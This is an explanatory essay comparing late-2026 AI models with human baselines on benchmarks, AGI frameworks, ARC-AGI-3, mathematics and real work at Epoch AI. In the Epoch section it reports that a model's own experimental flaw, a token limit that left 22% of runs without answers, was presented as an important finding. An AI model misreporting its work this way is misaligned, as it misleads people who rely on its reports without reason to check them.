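GPQA Diamond is a set of hard four-option multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts in the relevant science get about 81% right. Skilled people from other fields get 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the set includes only questions that most non-experts got wrong. By August 2026 the best AI model had scored 95%, which is above both human baselines. The choice of baseline would matter for a model that scored 60%, because it would be far above the non-experts but well below the experts.

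No single person earned the 81%, because each expert answered questions only in their own science. Suppose a physicist, a chemist and a biologist each get 80% in their own science and 30% in the other two, while a model gets 60% in all three:

| | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 80% | 30% | 30% | 47% |
| Chemist | 30% | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| Biologist | 30% | 30% | 80% | 47% |
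| Composite expert | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model has a higher average than any of the three people, but it dominates none of them, since each beats it in one science. The composite expert dominates the model, but it is three people. A university that employs all three scientists should compare the model with the composite, but one person is the fairer comparison for a school with one teacher for all three sciences.

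The best person alive is a harder baseline to use. Chess ratings identify the best player, but nobody knows who is best at diagnosis or at planning research, and such people rarely take benchmark tests. Average adults are easy to find, but they would fail at most jobs that require training, so beating them at those jobs is little evidence of skill.

### Three methods of measurement

*A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It adapts human tests to measure ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now out of date, but the scores show that progress in those two years was fast and uneven. The models did well on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories.

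Equal weights can hide a gap like that. A system that was perfect at everything else but could store no new memories would score 90%, although it would be unsuitable for many jobs. It would not count as AGI, because the definition requires a system to match the adult's versatility as well as proficiency, but a score of 90% makes it seem closer than it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* penalises uneven profiles, which cuts GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%.

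Google DeepMind's method, described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides thinking into ten faculties and has no total score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

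Researchers would test a system on each faculty with private tasks, so that it could not have trained on the answers. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would then calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues think a system that beat the median person in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Few people would meet this standard. If the faculties followed bell curves and all correlated at 0.3, the average for human mental tests, only about 4% of people would be above the median in all ten. At a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would be. So a machine that was only average at each faculty would be better rounded than an average person. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system in the 99th percentile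 for every faculty, which would match "almost anyone" in the sample. At a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 100,000 would do that well in all ten.

The method has not yet produced results for any model. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and many of the faculties lacked good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the post that announced the framework, lists the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these.

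ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in 2026, starts from the tasks rather than from a sample of people. It rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people think. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that correctly answers 90% of questions at level 2 for reasoning, 50% at level 4 and 10% at level 5 has a reasoning ability of about 4.

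A profile like this can help explain failures. Suppose a new task needs reasoning at level 3 and scientific knowledge at level 5, and the model is at level 4 for both. It will probably fail, likely because it doesn't know enough science. The profile also doesn't depend on which people are in a comparison group, but comparing the model with a nurse or a physicist would still require placing nurses and physicists on the same scales. A language model rates what each question demands, so its mistakes will affect the profile too.

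### Where models stood in August 2026

The four-score index that extends the ECI did put people and models on the same scales. Its human groups range from average adults, through skilled generalists and experts in the relevant domain, to committees of experts. This is how the best models compared with them at the end of August:

| Ability | Best models |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
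| Long tasks on a computer | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, but below experts |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, because nobody had tested recent models |

Models had a large lead over human experts in science. On one set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. On a similar set in biology, experts scored 61% and the best model 88%. But the questions mostly test recall of facts from across a whole field, and a working chemist knows only parts of chemistry well. Models had been ahead of every human group on this scale since 2023, long before they could do much useful research, so the lead is weak evidence of the ability to do science.

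The other comparisons are less reliable. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six for a typical model or human group. People without special training had mostly taken tests that humans find easy, while experts had mostly taken hard ones. The analysts therefore had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that committees are at least as good as their members. That is reasonable for chemistry but less so for puzzles, where discussion might lead a committee to reject the right answer.

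The analysts ran the calculation ten times, and four runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average adult at abstract puzzles but about to overtake even committees of experts on long computer tasks. Both placements fitted the scores equally well. The science result hardly changed, so it is the only one of the three that is secure.

In the six runs that agreed, the analysts projected that models would reach expert level at abstract puzzles by spring 2027. Within days, a new model's performance suggested that this could happen sooner.

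### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. Players have to explore to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who played the same game. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one *harness* and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and manages its memory. The standard harness keeps any notes the model writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

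Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results from early December that show similar gaps for newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

It isn't clear which column is the fairer comparison with people. The organisers use the same harness for every model so that they measure the model rather than its engineers' ingenuity. This is a reasonable precaution, because in an early test Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game using a harness researchers had built for it, but 0% with the same harness on a game the model had not seen.

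But the provider's harness contains nothing about any particular game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. Human players keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the higher scores are probably closer to a like-for-like comparison with people. The standard scores are better for comparing the models with each other.

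The human baseline also has problems. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the players as members of the public of various ages, jobs and levels of education, who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Each received about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. The organisers say that humans can solve 100% of the games. According to the LessWrong user momom2, this means only that at least two people out of ten solved each one. If exactly two in ten solved each game, the average person would have solved only 20%, but the human baseline, which again combines different people's results, would still be 100%.

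momom2 adds that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who succeeded. That makes people look better than they are, so it strengthens the model's result. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. However, momom2 also complains that the scoring gives no credit for beating the baseline, so a score of 100% can't show how far ahead a model is.

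ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than people in the number of actions it used, but not in money spent, because the 99.9% run cost about $18,800, enough to pay the basic fee for around 145 human players. It had also had far more training than any person, though probably not on these games.

Even so, the result is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have learned. The model wrote each game's rules in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan. The August index had put the best models below experts at abstract puzzles. Its scale was based mainly on older puzzles rather than these games, but the gap has probably narrowed a great deal since.

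### Mathematics

In mathematics, the best living mathematicians are the only human baseline left for AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath. A test can't show much about how good a model is once the model scores 98% on it, so attention has moved to problems that nobody had solved.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that the best mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. AI has therefore contributed to proofs that no human had managed alone, in a subject that many people regard as the height of human intellect.

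Success on open problems doesn't show that AI is now better than every mathematician at all of mathematics. Open problems are a biased sample, because people have already solved the problems that suit human minds best. A machine with different strengths would do better on the unsolved ones than on mathematics as a whole. The bias may be small, since the same models also do well on problems that people have solved. Mathematicians also have to choose which questions are worth asking and which ideas will help others in the field, and a proof doesn't test that. A person and a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis together, so the proof can't show what either would have achieved alone.

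Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 think the proofs and the games depend on the same abilities: working out a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. They are now designing a test of whether AI can come up with original ideas, which they consider the next gap.

### Where people still do better

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, so they leave out a lot of ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

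The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average, and every piece of their work would have been sent back for revision. The models did well at coding and analysing data, but worse on open-ended tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a graph too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple one.

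The models could also suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A good researcher would have first suspected a flaw in the experiment. This kind of error is worse than a wrong calculation because a person relying on the report would have no obvious reason to check it.

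The 65% figure probably understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because the researchers dropped a simple chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually got right first time. Epoch now partly automates that task. Still, the remaining tasks were real work, and the next generation of models also fell short. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tested six models again in November, including the two with the highest ECI scores, none met the standard for employees.

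In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, reports a similar pattern after giving Claude Fable 5.2 large, loosely defined projects. A *jagged profile* is a pattern of abilities that is far above the human level in some domains and below it in others. For one project, he asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It read Auden's published scholarship, covered all 35 major works on the syllabus and built a website, work that Mollick thought would have taken people months. He found no major errors.

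But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. The model also gave confident explanations of the rhythm and wording of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them itself.

Mollick admits that it is hard to tell whether the AI lacked taste or he failed to explain what he wanted. A human web designer with the same brief might also have guessed wrong. But in Epoch's test, the model had plenty of examples to follow and still missed the point, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

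He also had the model plan a business. He would have been impressed by the plan if his own students had written it, but he stopped before launch because he worried that customers would pay and get little in return. So he didn't know whether the model could have run the company. He thought it might work if a person spent a few hours a week filling the gaps.

The gap is probably widest in physical work, since none of these tests requires a body. A model can explain how to clear a blocked drain, but doing it in an unfamiliar house takes touch, balance and dexterity, and robots still fall far behind ordinary adults at such varied manual work. How much this counts against AI depends on whether clearing a drain tests intelligence. The task requires noticing, planning and adapting as well as strong hands. Anyone who excludes physical skill when comparing AI with people should also exclude it when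 comparing people with each other.

### No one model leads everywhere

To be the best at everything, an AI system would at least have to beat all other AI systems in every domain, and none currently does. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it had the highest overall ECI, at 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Lee broke these scores down by domain in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

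Which of the newer models ranks higher depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. But GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 domains including law, finance, biology and chip design, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it "bad at software engineering".

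The overall winner depends partly on which domains count. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate to concentrate on work where the best models will make the most difference, a sensible choice for a company deciding what to buy.

Leading models differ much less from one another than they do from people. A company that needs the best performance at everything can also send each job to whichever model does it best. This composite machine is as legitimate a comparison for a composite human as any single model is. Nobody has tested one across all the domains discussed here. It would still have any weaknesses that all the models share, which seem to include untidy, open-ended work.

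### Whether AGI has arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." He suggested that people might one day look back on this moment as the beginning of an era. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that he did not say the model had passed a test for AGI. Bauschard, who writes about education, prefers to call the model "proto-AGI" because it had not shown reliable ability across the full range of real life.

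The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was also impressed, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he says that success on a test with AGI in its name doesn't prove that a system is AGI. He expected the model to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Epoch's results the following month largely matched his predictions.

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI models are generally intelligent. They reason that general intelligence can't require mastery of every domain, because no human has mastered them all. They count humans as generally intelligent even though most people can't speak Mandarin, prove theorems or repair a car, so they argue that it is inconsistent to disqualify a machine for similar gaps.

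The argument is sound but limited, showing that a single failure doesn't prove a system isn't general. Today's best models surpass any individual in breadth, since no one person can write competently about contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese poetry in the same afternoon.

One objection is that people mostly lack specialised skills they never studied, while models can lack skills that nearly every adult has. An adult who forgot each day's work overnight, or who couldn't tell a broken experiment from a discovery even after years of research, would worry their colleagues much more than one who spoke no Mandarin. Burnell and colleagues think a system with a serious weakness in even one of their ten faculties would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

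Another objection is that people can fill their gaps, for example by learning Mandarin. On Chollet's definition, this ability to learn matters more than the skills a person already has. The objection was strong in February, since even a month later the best models could barely play ARC-AGI-3's games. It is much weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can learn them in fewer moves than most people. But learning the rules of a small game in one sitting is still far from learning a profession over several years, and the models' repeated failures of judgement suggest that they don't yet improve at everything through experience as people do.

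AGI has several definitions. Chen and colleagues are right that it has arrived if the term means competence across a very wide range of domains, but not if it means matching a well-educated adult in every important ability, or acquiring any skill that a human can. The evidence that it has arrived was stronger in late 2026 than in February under all three definitions, but the failures at Epoch are hard to reconcile with the two stricter ones.

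### Whether any system dominates a human

A machine could be AGI on either definition without dominating anyone, because one domain where the person is better is enough to prevent it.

No AI system dominates an ordinary healthy adult across all domains. The adult can carry a sleeping child upstairs and knows things about their family and home that no model has had the chance to learn. On computer work alone, whether a model dominates depends on the person. Epoch's designer made a better graph than Claude Fable 5.1, so that model does not dominate the designer. For an adult without professional skill of that kind, a leading model might already be at least as good at every computer task. Nobody has shown this, because the tests that DeepMind's framework requires for faculties such as attention and social cognition have only begun to appear.

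AI systems are much further from surpassing the best people in every domain. They beat everyone at chess, recall a wider range of facts than anyone, and now match or beat the best mathematicians at some kinds of proof. But the best surgeons, plumbers and designers are still better at their jobs than AI systems are.

Humanity combines the abilities of all these people, so no system can dominate it until machines have at least matched the best person in every domain. Humanity can also use its tools. Now that mathematicians prove theorems with Claude, it is hard to say what humanity can do without AI, except by looking at what it did before people used AI.

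Neither people nor AI systems can match or beat the other at everything. In chess and broad factual recall, for example, nobody can match the best models.
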